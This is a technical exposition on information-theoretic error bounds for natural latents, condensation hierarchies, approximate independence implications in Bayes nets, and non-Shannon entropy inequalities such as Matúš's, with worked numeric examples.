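
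Redundancy errors also add along a path. For any three variables, H(A|C) is at most H(A|B) + H(B|C), because B can be worked out from C and then A from B. If a thermostat reading determines its floor summary to within 0.01 bits, and the floor summary determines Λ to within 0.01 bits, the reading determines Λ to within 0.02 bits. This bound is only useful while the sum is below the entropy of Λ. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* considers a coin flip and a written record of it that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the coin and the record are repeatedly regenerated from each other, almost nothing about the original flip survives 100 rounds. Ten successive copies with that error rate are enough to reduce the original 1 bit of information to 0.008 bits. A tall stack can therefore have small mediation errors and still end in a latent that can't be determined from any single room.

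### Dropping detail

The chain rule also bounds the damage from coarsening a summary S of two variables to g(S):

I(X₁;X₂|g(S)) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|S) + H(S|g(S)).

To prove this, we add S to X₂. This cannot reduce the information shared with X₁, so I(X₁;X₂|g(S)) is at most I(X₁;X₂S|g(S)). By the chain rule, this bound is the sum of I(X₁;S|g(S)) and I(X₁;X₂|S,g(S)). Since S determines g(S), the second term equals I(X₁;X₂|S), the old leak. The first term is at most H(S|g(S)), because X₁ cannot provide more information about S than g(S) leaves unknown. Coarsening therefore adds little to the leak when the coarse summary nearly determines the fine one.

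The leak can grow by the full amount of information that g discards. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each contain a copy of the same fair coin flip along with independent noise, and let S be the coin flip. Given S, the two variables share no information. If g discards the coin flip, H(S|g(S)) is 1 bit, and the leak rises from 0 to 1 bit. Rounding a temperature can increase the leak more. Going from tenths of a degree to whole degrees discards up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and two chunks of gas each large enough to determine the tenths share all of the discarded bits.

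Dropping detail can add error even to an excellent summary, because the added error depends on the detail dropped and not on the leak beforehand. Some detail adds little error because it contains little information: a warning flag that is on one time in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. Other detail adds no error because only one of the variables reveals it. The proof bounds the added error by I(X₁;S|g(S)), and by symmetry I(X₂;S|g(S)) is also a bound, so the added error is at most the smaller of the two. A summary can drop the serial number of one room's thermostat without adding error if the other room's air carries no information about it. Coarsening in several steps adds no extra error either, since the entropies dropped at each step add up to H(S|g(S)) for the whole sequence.

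Dropping detail can also reduce the leak. For the two independent coins, coarsening their parity (whether they differ) to a constant lowers the leak from 1 bit to 0. The chain rule also limits this effect, because refining g(S) to S raises the leak by at most H(S|g(S)). So adding or removing h bits of detail can change the leak by at most h bits in either direction, and the shared bit and the parity reach the two extremes.

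### Condensation

Whether a summary works therefore depends on both its size and which variables each piece of information concerns. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, introduced in *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025), labels each latent with the set of observed variables it serves. With three observed variables, there are seven possible labels, from {1} to {1,2,3}. Each label has one latent, which may be a constant. The latents whose labels include i must together determine the observed variable Xᵢ exactly.

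*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) uses the example of an information desk to explain how to score such a system. A clerk keeps notebooks tagged with questions. Guests ask one or more questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The score is the total amount of text fetched, and lower is better. A good set of notebooks therefore puts shared material in one notebook instead of repeating it, and keeps irrelevant material out of notebooks that the clerk fetches often.

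For random variables, the cost of a question about a set B of observed variables is the conditioned score,

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose labels strictly contain A),

where the sum covers every latent Y_A whose label A overlaps B. The score is never below H(X_B), the joint entropy of the variables in question. A condensation has error ε if no score exceeds this minimum by more than ε, and it is perfect if ε is zero.

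In an example from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then independently one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so a question about two words takes 4 bits, although their joint entropy is only 3, because both words include the topic bit. If the topic is stored once under the label {1,2,3}, with 1 bit for each word, every question takes exactly as many bits as its entropy. But if the topic is stored under {2,3}, word 1 needs its own copy, and a question about words 1 and 2 takes 4 bits again.

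Condensation applies the two conditions on natural latents throughout a hierarchy. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), a condensation is perfect exactly when each latent is a function of any single variable it serves, and the latents form a Bayes net in which latents that serve more variables sit above those that serve subsets of them. The paper's main example has 36 points in the plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A model that generates all the points from one large random vector is efficient only for a question about all of them. A layered model, with latents for the cluster centres, the group centres and the shape the clusters share, does well on most questions, but its scores are not perfect because a few points do not determine a cluster's centre exactly.

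Converting between the two theories adds little error. Suppose Λ is a natural latent for n variables, with mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε. We can build a condensation by storing Λ under the label for all the variables and each Xᵢ under its own label. The information needed to answer a question about a subset B of the variables is then H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xᵢ|Λ) over B. By mediation, this is at most H(Λ,X_B) + ε, and by redundancy, H(Λ,X_B) is at most H(X_B) + ε, so the condensation has an error of at most 2ε. In the other direction, Gillen and Chiang take any set of variables and combine all the latents used for more than one of them. The combined latent has a mediation error of at most ε, but it satisfies only a weaker form of redundancy, in which all the variables but one together reveal it.

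### When two condensations correspond

A hierarchy would be more useful if other people organising the same variables arrived at the same one. Eisenstat proved such a result for perfect condensations. A latent and everything above it form a bundle, and bundles with the same label in two perfect condensations are functions of each other.

In imperfect condensations, information may have leaked into neighbouring latents, so the theorem compares a bundle in one model with a somewhat larger bundle in the other, and bounds the uncertainty about the smaller bundle given the larger one. The error is the uncertainty about certain latents given the observed variables, plus conditional mutual informations that measure how far the latents depart from the Bayes net. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives conditions under which each term is small. The number of terms depends on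 how many unwanted latents the proof must exclude from the larger bundle, so in the worst case the bound grows with model size.

As in the building, local checks within a single model give an error bound that grows with the number of nodes. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* splits the excess of a score over its minimum into two parts: the KL divergence from the true distribution of the latents to the one that the hierarchy prescribes, and the uncertainty about the latents that remains given the observed variables. Neither part can exceed the excess, so a small excess guarantees that both are small. But if we know only that each local independence in the hierarchy holds to within ε, the KL divergence can reach ε times one less than the number of relevant latents.

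Even an exact hierarchy may not be unique. Eisenstat considers a random walk and builds a tree by cutting its time span into two intervals, then cutting each of those, and so on. The latent for an interval is the walker's position at the cut. The tree satisfies its independence conditions exactly wherever the cuts fall, but the latents of two trees with different cuts don't match one to one. A few latents in one tree nearly determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat gets a one-to-one correspondence only by also requiring different latents to cover clearly different sets of variables. He suggests that this requirement is too strict for scenes with structure at many neighbouring scales, such as a real tree and its branches.

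Some variables have no good condensation. Demski traces this to negative interaction information, and a simple case is the two coins and their parity, labeled X₁, X₂ and X₃. Each has 1 bit of entropy, and any two, or all three, have 2 bits. Adding the scores for the three single variables, subtracting the scores for the three pairs and adding the score for all three cancels every latent except the one labeled {1,2,3}, leaving that latent's entropy. If every score equaled its minimum, which is the entropy of the variables it covers, the result would be 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit, but entropy can't be negative. If each score may exceed its minimum by up to ε, the result can rise by at most 4ε, so ε must be at least a quarter of a bit for any choice of latents.

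Experiments so far have tested the score more than the correspondence. Kirchner planted seven shared concepts in sequences of eight tokens, arranged as a binary tree with one concept for the whole sequence, one for each half and one for each adjacent pair. A sparse autoencoder, which extracts rarely active features from a neural network, closed 86 per cent of the gap between the score for raw tokens and the best possible score. In another task, where the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, scored better because its coarse features captured more of the 50-way choice. Kirchner did not test whether two models with good scores find the same concepts, but suggests doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starting points.

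## Combining independence statements in a Bayes net

The latents of a condensation form a Bayes net, and small errors at its nodes can add up to a large error for the whole net. Modellers often use a Bayes net more narrowly, to derive new independence statements from known ones. They start with a short list of statements, one per variable, draw the arrows to match, and read many further independences off the graph. If the listed statements hold only approximately, the derived ones will too, and the modeller needs to know how large their errors can be.

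### Reading independences off the arrows

A standard example has five variables. The season S affects whether it rains (R) and whether a sprinkler runs (K). Rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet (W), and a wet pavement may be slippery (L). The net stands for the equation

P(S,R,K,W,L) = P(S) P(R|S) P(K|S) P(W|R,K) P(L|W).

In this order every arrow points forwards, from an earlier variable to a later one. Each variable must be independent of all earlier ones given its parents. For S and R this requires nothing, since S comes first and R has no predecessor except its parent S. Three building statements remain:

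- K is independent of R given S.
- W is independent of S given R and K.
- L is independent of S, R and K given W.

A graphical test called d-separation finds every other independence that these statements imply. To determine whether A and B are independent given C, the test checks every trail between A and B, meaning every path along the arrows in either direction. A variable where two arrows of the trail meet head to head blocks the trail unless C contains that variable or one downstream of it. Any other variable on the trail blocks it only if C contains that variable. If every trail is blocked, C d-separates A from B, and the two are independent given C. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that an independence follows from the building statements exactly when d-separation finds it.

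Two forward trails connect S to L, one through R and W and the other through K and W. R blocks the first and K blocks the second, and no other trail avoids both, so season and slipperiness are independent given rain and sprinkler, a statement that was not on the list. Rain and sprinkler are independent given the season, because S blocks the trail R ← S → K, and the trail R → W ← K is blocked where its arrows meet head to head at W. Also learning that the pavement is slippery opens the trail through W and makes rain and sprinkler dependent, just as the two coins became dependent once their parity was known. If it has not rained, for example, the sprinkler becomes the likely cause.

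### Each error counts once

Programs that learn a net from data estimate how much information variables share, and these estimates are small rather than zero. The independence statements used to build the net therefore have errors. The relaxation factor λ determines how much they can grow, since the error of a derived statement is at most λ times the sum of these errors.

The shortest interesting derivation has two premises. If A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of C. With errors, the argument takes two lines:

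I(A;C) ≤ I(A;BC)

I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B).

B and C together carry at least as much information about A as C alone. Combined with the chain rule, this means the error of the conclusion is at most the sum of the errors of the premises, so λ = 1.

The same steps work for the pavement. To bound the dependence between season and slipperiness given rain and sprinkler, first add W:

I(S;L|RK) ≤ I(S;WL|RK) = I(S;W|RK) + I(S;L|RKW).

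The term I(S;W|RK) is the error of the building statement for W. The term I(S;L|RKW) is at most I(SRK;L|W), the error of the statement for L, because by the chain rule that error is the sum of I(RK;L|W) and I(S;L|RKW). If the statement for W has an error of 0.01 bits and the one for L has an error of 0.02 bits, the mutual information between season and slipperiness given rain and sprinkler is at most 0.03 bits.

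Batya Kenig proved in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (2021) that, in every net, any independence found by d-separation fails by at most the sum of the errors of the building statements. Kenig's simpler proof in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) removes variables one at a time from the end of the order. Only one building statement mentions the last variable, Xₙ. If the derived statement does not mention Xₙ, the smaller net already implies it, and the error for Xₙ is not added. If Xₙ is on one side of the derived statement, the proof adds the missing parents of Xₙ, as the pavement derivation added W, and splits the result with the chain rule. One part involves only earlier variables, and the error of the building statement for Xₙ bounds the other. If Xₙ is behind the bar, the proof moves it to one of the sides, which leads back to the previous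 case. The proof therefore counts each building error at most once.

No factor below 1 would do. Suppose that X₂, …, Xₙ may depend on each other in any way but should all be independent of X₁. The building statements are that each Xᵢ is independent of X₁ given X₂, …, Xᵢ₋₁, and the chain rule gives

I(X₁;X₂…Xₙ) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₃|X₂) + … + I(X₁;Xₙ|X₂…Xₙ₋₁).

The derived error equals the sum.

Even with a factor of 1, errors can add up as the net grows. If a hundred building statements each fail by 0.001 bits, a derived statement can fail by 0.1 bits, which by Pinsker's inequality means a difference of at most 19 percentage points of probability. But only the variables in the derived statement and their ancestors count, because all other variables can be deleted from the net without affecting the derivation. A derived statement about a few variables near the top of a very large net may therefore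 have a small error.

### Splicing two diagrams

D-separation starts from a single net. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* also covers deriving another diagram from several that a distribution approximately satisfies. As before, a diagram's error is the KL divergence from the true distribution P to the diagram's product of factors.

The most useful rule is the Frankenstein rule. Suppose P satisfies one diagram to within ε₁ and another, over the same variables, to within ε₂. Suppose also that the variables can be ordered so that every arrow in both diagrams points forwards. Then we can build a new diagram by copying all of each variable's incoming arrows from one diagram or the other, and P satisfies the new diagram to within ε₁ + ε₂.

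The proof needs only the formula for a diagram's error. Number the variables in the shared order. As with the rebuilt chain, the KL divergence splits into one term per variable, so the error of diagram j is

Dⱼ = d₁ⱼ + d₂ⱼ + … + dₙⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ = I(Xᵢ; all earlier variables | parents of Xᵢ in diagram j). This is the error of one building statement, so a diagram's error in bits is the sum that appears in Kenig's theorem.

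All arrows in the spliced diagram point forwards, so it has no loops and the same formula applies. Its error is a sum with one term per variable. The term for Xᵢ is dᵢ₁ if its arrows come from diagram 1 and dᵢ₂ if they come from diagram 2. None of the unchosen terms is negative, so the error is at most the sum of all the terms, D₁ + D₂, which is at most ε₁ + ε₂. The proof extends to any number of diagrams that share an order.

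For example, suppose one engineer finds that the third of four thermometers depends on the earlier ones only through the second, to within 0.01 bits, and makes no assumption about the others. Another engineer finds that the fourth depends on the earlier ones only through the third, to within 0.02 bits. Splicing their diagrams removes the arrows that either engineer found unnecessary. If the second thermometer depends on the first, the result is the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, with an error of at most 0.03 bits.

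Splicing can fail without the shared order. Every distribution of two variables satisfies both X → Y and Y → X with zero error, because P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y). But taking X's incoming arrows from X → Y and Y's from Y → X leaves no arrows, so the spliced diagram would make any two variables independent.

A finer version of the rule counts only the terms that the new diagram uses, which helps when there are many diagrams. If each of three dice shares at most 0.01 bits of information with the other two together, the joint independence rule bounds their total dependence by 0.03 bits. The finer version lowers the bound to 0.02 bits, because the first die has no predecessors and adds nothing to the term-by-term sum.

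### Moving, transferring and stitching

Some changes to a diagram add no error. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, which could describe a product after each of four steps on an assembly line, any variable can be the root, with the arrows pointing away from it. Moving the root from X₁ to X₂ replaces P(x₁)P(x₂|x₁) with P(x₂)P(x₁|x₂). Both equal P(x₁,x₂), so the product of factors and the error stay the same. The re-rooted diagram describes the same statistics, but it is useless for predicting what happens if a worker intervenes at step 2.

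Factorisation transfer brings in a second distribution. If Q satisfies a diagram exactly and D(P||Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the diagram to within ε. A gambler may model a series of die rolls as fair and independent (Q), when the real rolls (P) have a slight bias and slight correlations. If D(P||Q) is 0.01 bits, the real rolls have at most 0.01 bits of dependence. The reason is an identity:

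D(P||Q) = (error of P for the diagram) + Σ (average divergence of Q(xᵢ|parents) from P(xᵢ|parents)).

The terms in the sum measure how wrong Q's individual factors are, and dropping them proves the rule. For the diagram A ← B → C, the rule is the earlier result that no exact Markov chain is closer to P than the one built from P's own factors.

Stitching joins diagrams over different sets of variables. One diagram might describe the inside of a control system (X) and another its environment (Z), with the sensors and actuators (Y) appearing in both. If X and Z interact only through Y, Y is a Markov blanket between them. Suppose Y is approximately a Markov blanket, with conditional mutual information I(X;Z|Y) = ε₃, and the diagrams over X and Y and over Z and Y have errors ε₁ and ε₂. The stitched diagram has an error of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃, provided that one ordering of the variables is consistent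 with both diagrams and no variable in Y has parents in X in one diagram and parents in Z in the other. In the example, a sensor that reads the environment takes its incoming arrows from the environment's diagram, and an actuator takes its incoming arrows from the control system's.

The bound comes from writing the three errors as averages of logarithms and adding them. The factors for the Y variables appear twice, once from each diagram. The stitched diagram uses one copy of each, and the conditions ensure that the unused copies contain only Y variables and multiply to a probability distribution R(y). The sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ is therefore the error of the stitched diagram plus D(P(y)||R(y)). This last term cannot be negative, so the proof again drops it to get the bound.

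Wentworth and Lorell add a rule, the Dangly Bit Lemma, for variables that are nearly determined by others. If X determines Y to within ε bits, meaning H(Y|X) ≤ ε, one can add a copy of Y as a child of X in any diagram that contains X. This raises the error by I(Y;Z|X), where Z is the diagram's other variables, and that increase is at most H(Y|X). For example, if a patch of a photograph determines a bicycle's colour to within 0.01 bits, adding a node for the colour to a diagram that contains the patch raises the error by at most 0.01 bits.

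### A bookkeeping rule that failed

Other rules derive a new diagram from a single old one, and *Some Rules* presents them as bookkeeping that never increases the error. One rule lets us add an arrow from V to X if it creates no loop. We can then order the variables so that V comes before X. If Z is X's old parents and W is the other earlier variables, the chain rule gives I(X;W|VZ) ≤ I(X;VW|Z), so conditioning on V doesn't increase the error here, even though conditioning can create dependence in general. Merging two variables into one node is also safe if it creates no loop.

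The original list also included a false rule. In a group of variables with an arrow between every pair, it allowed any reordering of the arrows that created no loop. For a counterexample, let A and B be the coins and C their parity. They satisfy A → C ← B with zero error. B and C form a fully connected pair, so the rule would permit reversing the arrow between them, which produces A → C → B. That diagram requires A and B to be independent given C, but given C they share one bit of information. The reversal was supposed to add no error, but it raises the error from 0 to 1 bit.

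A correction to the post limits the rule to groups that no arrow enters from outside. In such a group, the factors multiply to the group's joint distribution in any order, so reordering changes nothing. In October 2024, one theorem, proved by Wentworth and Lorell, replaced the whole list. If every distribution that exactly satisfies diagram G also exactly satisfies diagram H, then any distribution's error for H is at most its error for G. The coins are consistent with this theorem because they satisfy A → C ← B exactly but not A → C → B, so the premise fails.

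To prove this, let Q be the product of G's factors, computed from P. Q satisfies G exactly, so it also satisfies H exactly. The error of P for G is D(P||Q) by definition, and by factorisation transfer the error of P for H is no larger.

*Some Rules* also lists d-separation among the bookkeeping rules and leaves its proof as an exercise. If Q is the product of the net's factors, then D(P||Q) is the sum of the building errors, and A and B are exactly independent given C under Q. Ignoring all variables except A, B and C cannot increase the divergence between P and Q, so by factorisation transfer, I(A;B|C) under P is at most the sum of the building errors. This is a shorter proof of Kenig's bound. Kenig's proof is more general because it uses only the basic inequalities that all entropies satisfy, so it also holds for functions that satisfy them but are not the entropy of any distribution.

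The shorter proof also shows that if a directed graph's building statements nearly hold in P, a single distribution close to P satisfies all of them exactly, along with all their consequences. For an arbitrary list of independence statements, there may be no such distribution near P.

### Using a premise more than once

Without a graph, one can still derive independences using the semigraphoid axioms, the rules that underlie d-separation. One axiom swaps the two sides of a statement, which leaves its error unchanged. The other three drop a variable from a statement, move a variable into the conditioning set, or join two statements into one, and they follow from the chain rule.

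None of these steps multiplies an error. Each splits a quantity into non-negative parts, drops some of them, or combines them, always under the same distribution P. The Frankenstein rule does the same but also adds non-negative terms to reach a simpler bound.

The factor can exceed 1 when a derivation uses the same premise repeatedly, because each use adds that premise's error again. For arbitrary premises over n variables, Kenig's 2023 preprint of the longer paper lists a bound on this factor of (2ⁿ)!, which is 40,320 for three variables and about 21 trillion for four. So even if each premise has an error of only a billionth of a bit, the bound could be too loose to be useful for a conclusion about four variables.

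The factor is smaller when the premises are restricted to marginal statements, which condition on no variables, such as "the two coins are independent". For a conclusion that X and Y are independent, possibly given other variables, Kenig first proved a factor of |X|·|Y|, where |X| is the number of variables in X. The proof splits the conclusion into |X|·|Y| statements, each about one variable from X and one from Y. It bounds the error of each statement separately by the sum of the premises' errors, so it may count the same premise's error |X|·|Y| times.

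Kenig and Dan Suciu had earlier proved the same factor for saturated statements, which mention every variable in the model. With n variables, the factor is at most n²/4, since X and Y together contain at most n. Kenig later showed that breaking up one side is enough for both marginal and saturated premises, which reduces the factor to the smaller of |X| and |Y|, at most n/2.

| Premises | Earlier factor | Current factor | Current factor for 20 variables |
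|---|---|---|---|
| Building statements of a directed graph | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal statements | \|X\|·\|Y\| | smaller of \|X\| and \|Y\| | at most 10 |
| Saturated statements | \|X\|·\|Y\|, at most n²/4 | smaller of \|X\| and \|Y\| | at most 10 |

With 20 variables and premises whose errors sum to 0.01 bits, the improvement lowers the worst-case bound from 1 bit to 0.1. If either side of the conclusion is a single variable, the factor is 1, as for a directed graph. Kenig proves that the factor cannot be lowered for directed graphs, but not for marginal or saturated premises, so the true factor for those may be smaller. All these bounds apply only to conclusions derived using the semigraphoid axioms alone. Reading independences off an undirected graph usually requires another axiom, intersection, which does not follow from the chain rule and for which no finite factor bounds the error.

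## Independence statements whose small errors do not stay small

The intersection rule says that if X is independent of Y given W, and X is independent of W given Y, then X is independent of Y and W together. The rule holds for strictly positive distributions, which give every combination of values a probability above zero, but it does not hold for every distribution.

By the premises, P(x|y,w) equals both P(x|w) and P(x|y), so P(x|y) equals P(x|w) for every pair of values y and w that can occur together. If all pairs can occur, we can hold w fixed and vary y, and P(x|y) never changes. Y therefore carries no information about X, and neither does W. The proof requires every pair to be possible, but it holds however improbable some pairs are.

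### Two good copies of one coin

Let X be a fair coin, and let Y and W be copies of X, each independently wrong with probability δ. If δ is zero, all three coins are identical and both premises hold exactly, because someone who knows W already knows X and learns nothing more about it from Y. But X shares one full bit of information with the pair (Y, W). The rule does not apply in this case because Y and W never differ.

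Now let δ be 0.001. All eight combinations of values are possible, including the one-in-a-million case where both copies are wrong, so the distribution is strictly positive. The first premise's error, I(X;Y|W), is 0.0094 bits, within its upper bound H(X|W) of 0.011 bits. By symmetry, the other premise has the same error. The conclusion's error is 0.998 bits. As δ goes to zero, the premises' errors approach zero while the conclusion's error approaches 1 bit.

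Kenig proved that the intersection rule has no finite relaxation factor, even for strictly positive distributions. The proof uses a distribution built from seven independent pieces, one of which is three bits that almost always agree. The smaller example of the two noisy copies is enough to prove the same result.

The failure matters for programs that learn undirected graphs (Markov networks). Such a program draws an edge between two variables unless they are independent given all the others. The user can then infer further independences from the graph, because it implies that A and B are independent given any set of variables whose removal cuts every path between them. In the coin example, X and Y share 0.0094 bits given W, X and W share 0.0094 bits given Y, and Y and W share nothing given X. If the program treats variables that share less than 0.01 bits as independent, it draws no edges.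 The graph then implies that the three coins are all independent, although they agree 99.8 per cent of the time and have 1.98 bits of dependence.

Using a directed graph avoids this mistake. With the order X, Y, W, the program first compares Y with X alone, finds 0.99 bits of dependence and draws an arrow from X to Y. Any independence it later derives by d-separation is off by at most the sum of the errors made in building the graph.

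Natural latents depend on the same failure. For two parts, the lenient redundancy errors are I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). These are the errors in the intersection rule's premises, with Λ in place of X. If both were zero and every pair of values of X₁ and X₂ were possible, Λ would be independent of both parts and so useless as a summary of them. Two chunks of gas can share an informative latent such as temperature because the redundancy errors are small but not zero.

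### How rare the mismatches are

The rule becomes usable if Y and W often take mismatched values. Suppose that every pair has at least a fraction c of the probability it would have if Y and W were independent, so P(y,w) ≥ c·P(y)P(w), and that each premise fails by at most η bits. By Pinsker's inequality, P(x|y,w) is on average within

t = √(η · (ln 2)/2)

of P(x|w) in total variation, and also within t of P(x|y). By the triangle inequality, P(x|y) and P(x|w) are on average within 2t of each other. This average is over pairs as they actually occur. If Y and W were drawn independently, the average could be larger, but by no more than a factor of 1/c. Since P(x) is the average of P(x|y) over y, it follows that P(x|w) is on average within 2t/c of P(x), and that P(x|y,w) is on average within t + 2t/c.

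If η is 0.0001 bits and c is one half, knowing Y and W changes the probability of any event about X by at most 2.9 percentage points on average. For the noisy coins, c is only 0.004 and the bound is about 29, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. Even when c is large, the bound scales with the square root of the premises' errors.

### An example with four variables

The intersection rule fails near distributions that its own condition excludes. Other rules hold for every distribution, with no such condition, and still have no finite factor. One of them has four premises:

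- A is independent of B.
- C is independent of D given A.
- C is independent of D given B.
- B is independent of C given D.

If all four hold exactly, C is independent of D. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, found a distribution that nearly satisfies the premises of a closely related rule, and Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, adapted it to this one. It has four possible outcomes:

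| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − ε |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − ε |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

We can think of B as a fair coin and A as a switch that is almost always off. When A is off, D equals B and C is 0. When A is on, D is 0 and C is the opposite of B.

Three premises hold exactly. A and B are independent because the coin is fair whatever the position of the switch. C and D are independent given A because, for each value of A, one of them is constant, and a constant is independent of everything. They are also independent given B because D is always 0 when B is 0, and C is always 0 when B is 1.

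The last premise fails slightly. When D is 0, B and C are each occasionally 1, but never at the same time. For ε = 0.01, each is 1 in about 2 per cent of these cases, so if they were independent, they would both be 1 about once in 2,600 cases. Ruling out such a rare coincidence makes B and C only slightly dependent given D, with I(B;C|D) equal to 0.00029 bits.

The conclusion has a much larger error. C is 1 only one time in a hundred, but D is then always 0, so learning that C is 1 gives almost a full bit of information about D. On average, C gives 0.0098 bits about D, which is 34 times the error of the premise.

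When ε shrinks tenfold, the conclusion's error shrinks about tenfold, but the premise's error shrinks a hundredfold, because the missing coincidence requires two rare events at once. The errors below are in millionths of a bit.

| ε | Error of the premise | Error of the conclusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 289 | 9,784 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 2.89 | 998 | 346 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0289 | 100 | 3,465 |

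The ratio of the conclusion's error to the premise's error grows like 0.35/ε as ε shrinks, so no finite factor bounds it. But the conclusion's error still goes to zero as the premise's error does, unlike in the coin example. If the premise fails by η bits, the conclusion fails by about 0.59√η bits.

### Matúš's inequality

The exact rule follows from a family of inequalities that the mathematician František Matúš proved. In the form that *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* (2023) gives, with the letters changed to match the example, every whole number k ≥ 1 satisfies

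I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + (k+3)/2 · I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + (k+1)/2 · I(B;C|D) + (1/k) · I(B;D|C).

Every term on the right except the last is the error in a premise. If the premises hold exactly, only I(B;D|C)/k remains. Since k can be as large as we like, I(C;D) must be zero.

With imperfect premises, raising k shrinks the last term but multiplies two of the errors. In the example with ε = 0.01, I(B;D|C) is 0.92 bits. The inequality bounds the conclusion's error by 0.92 bits for k = 1, 0.023 bits for k = 80, and 0.145 bits for k = 1,000. The best of these bounds is a little over twice the true error.

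This trade-off gives a general bound. Write η for the sum of the premises' errors and R for I(B;D|C). Rounding √(2R/η) up to a whole number and using it as k gives

I(C;D) ≤ √(2Rη) + 2η.

If B has only two values, R is at most 1 bit, so when the premises fail by 0.0001 bits in total, the conclusion fails by at most 0.015 bits. The switch-and-coin distribution shows that no bound can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. *Information Inequalities for Five Random Variables* (2025) describes the same limit geometrically, as a quadratic outer bound on a two-dimensional slice of the set of possible entropies.

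### Relaxation in the limit

Kenig and Suciu showed that Matúš's inequality is an instance of a general pattern. Take an implication between independence statements that holds exactly, subject to a condition explained below. Then for every α > 0, however small, there is a finite λ such that

error of the conclusion ≤ λ · (sum of the premises' errors) + α · H(all variables).

They call this relaxation in the limit. Reducing α usually requires a larger λ. In Matúš's inequality, λ is (k+3)/2 and α is 1/k, since I(B;D|C) never exceeds the total entropy.

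Kenig and Suciu illustrate the extra term with three ordinary numbers. Let x₁ and x₃ be non-negative, and let x₂² be at most x₁x₃. If x₁ is zero, then x₂ must be zero too. But x₂ is not bounded by any fixed multiple of x₁: with x₁ = 0.0001 and x₃ = 1, x₂ can be 0.01, and the ratio grows further as x₁ shrinks. What does hold is

x₂ ≤ x₁/α + (α/4) · x₃

for every positive α. With α = 0.02, both terms on the right are 0.005, and their sum is exactly 0.01.

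The theorem is less useful for large models because the extra term scales with the entropy of the whole system, even if the conclusion concerns only two variables. For 20 independent fair coins, the total entropy is 20 bits, so α must be below 0.0005 to keep the extra term below 0.01 bits. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists but gives no formula for it, so a modeller still needs a specific inequality like Matúš's to get a number.

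### Flat and curved boundaries

Four variables have 15 entropies, one for each non-empty subset, so each joint distribution corresponds to a point in a 15-dimensional space. Together with their limits, these points form a convex cone. Kaced and Romashchenko explain the missing factor by comparing simpler shapes in the plane, where the height y is the premises' error, the horizontal position x is the conclusion's error, and no point at height zero lies to the right of x = 0. If the shape is a polygon, its edge rises from the origin at an angle, so x is at most a fixed multiple of y near the origin. If the edge is a curve that starts out horizontal, x can grow like √y, which exceeds any fixed multiple of y when y is small enough. Matúš proved that for four or more variables the cone of entropies is not bounded by finitely many flat faces.

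Shannon's inequalities describe a larger cone with finitely many flat faces. They are the inequalities that follow from entropies, conditional entropies and conditional mutual informations never being negative. For n variables, all of them follow from a basic list with one inequality per variable and 2ⁿ⁻² per pair of variables, which makes 28 inequalities for four variables and 11,530 for ten. Shannon's inequalities are enough to prove the chain rule and the semigraphoid axioms, but not Matúš's inequality. For k = 1, Matúš's inequality is the one that Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung published in 1998 as the first known entropy inequality that does not follow from Shannon's. The proof of Matúš's inequality adds artificial copies of some variables, and according to *Non-Shannon Information Inequalities in Four Random Variables* (2011), the number of copies grows without limit as k increases.

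An exact implication that follows from Shannon's inequalities alone always has a finite factor λ. Any consequence of finitely many linear inequalities can be proved by multiplying some of them by finite constants and adding the results, and λ is the largest constant that multiplies a premise. The four-variable rule has no finite λ, so it does not follow from Shannon's inequalities alone.

The constants solve a system of at most 2ⁿ linear equations with coefficients of 0, 1 and −1. By Cramer's rule, each constant is a ratio of two determinants. The numerator is a sum of at most (2ⁿ)! terms, each no larger than 1, and the denominator is a non-zero whole number, which gives the bound of (2ⁿ)!.

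Kenig and Suciu first conjectured that λ = 1 always suffices, then found a counterexample that needs λ = 3. In this report's notation, suppose that A and B each determine a latent Λ, that A and B are independent given C and independent given D, that C and D are independent given E, and that A and E are independent. Then Λ must be constant, because when two variables are independent given a third, the third determines anything they both determine. So C and D each determine Λ, and therefore E does too. A and E are independent, so anything they both determine is constant.

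To follow the errors, we use the fact that H(Λ) is at most H(Λ|A) + H(Λ|B) + I(A;B), and likewise when a further variable stands behind every bar. The four steps are

H(Λ|C) ≤ H(Λ|A) + H(Λ|B) + I(A;B|C)

H(Λ|D) ≤ H(Λ|A) + H(Λ|B) + I(A;B|D)

H(Λ|E) ≤ H(Λ|C) + H(Λ|D) + I(C;D|E)

H(Λ) ≤ H(Λ|A) + H(Λ|E) + I(A;E).

Substituting each line into the next gives

H(Λ) ≤ 3H(Λ|A) + 2H(Λ|B) + I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;E).

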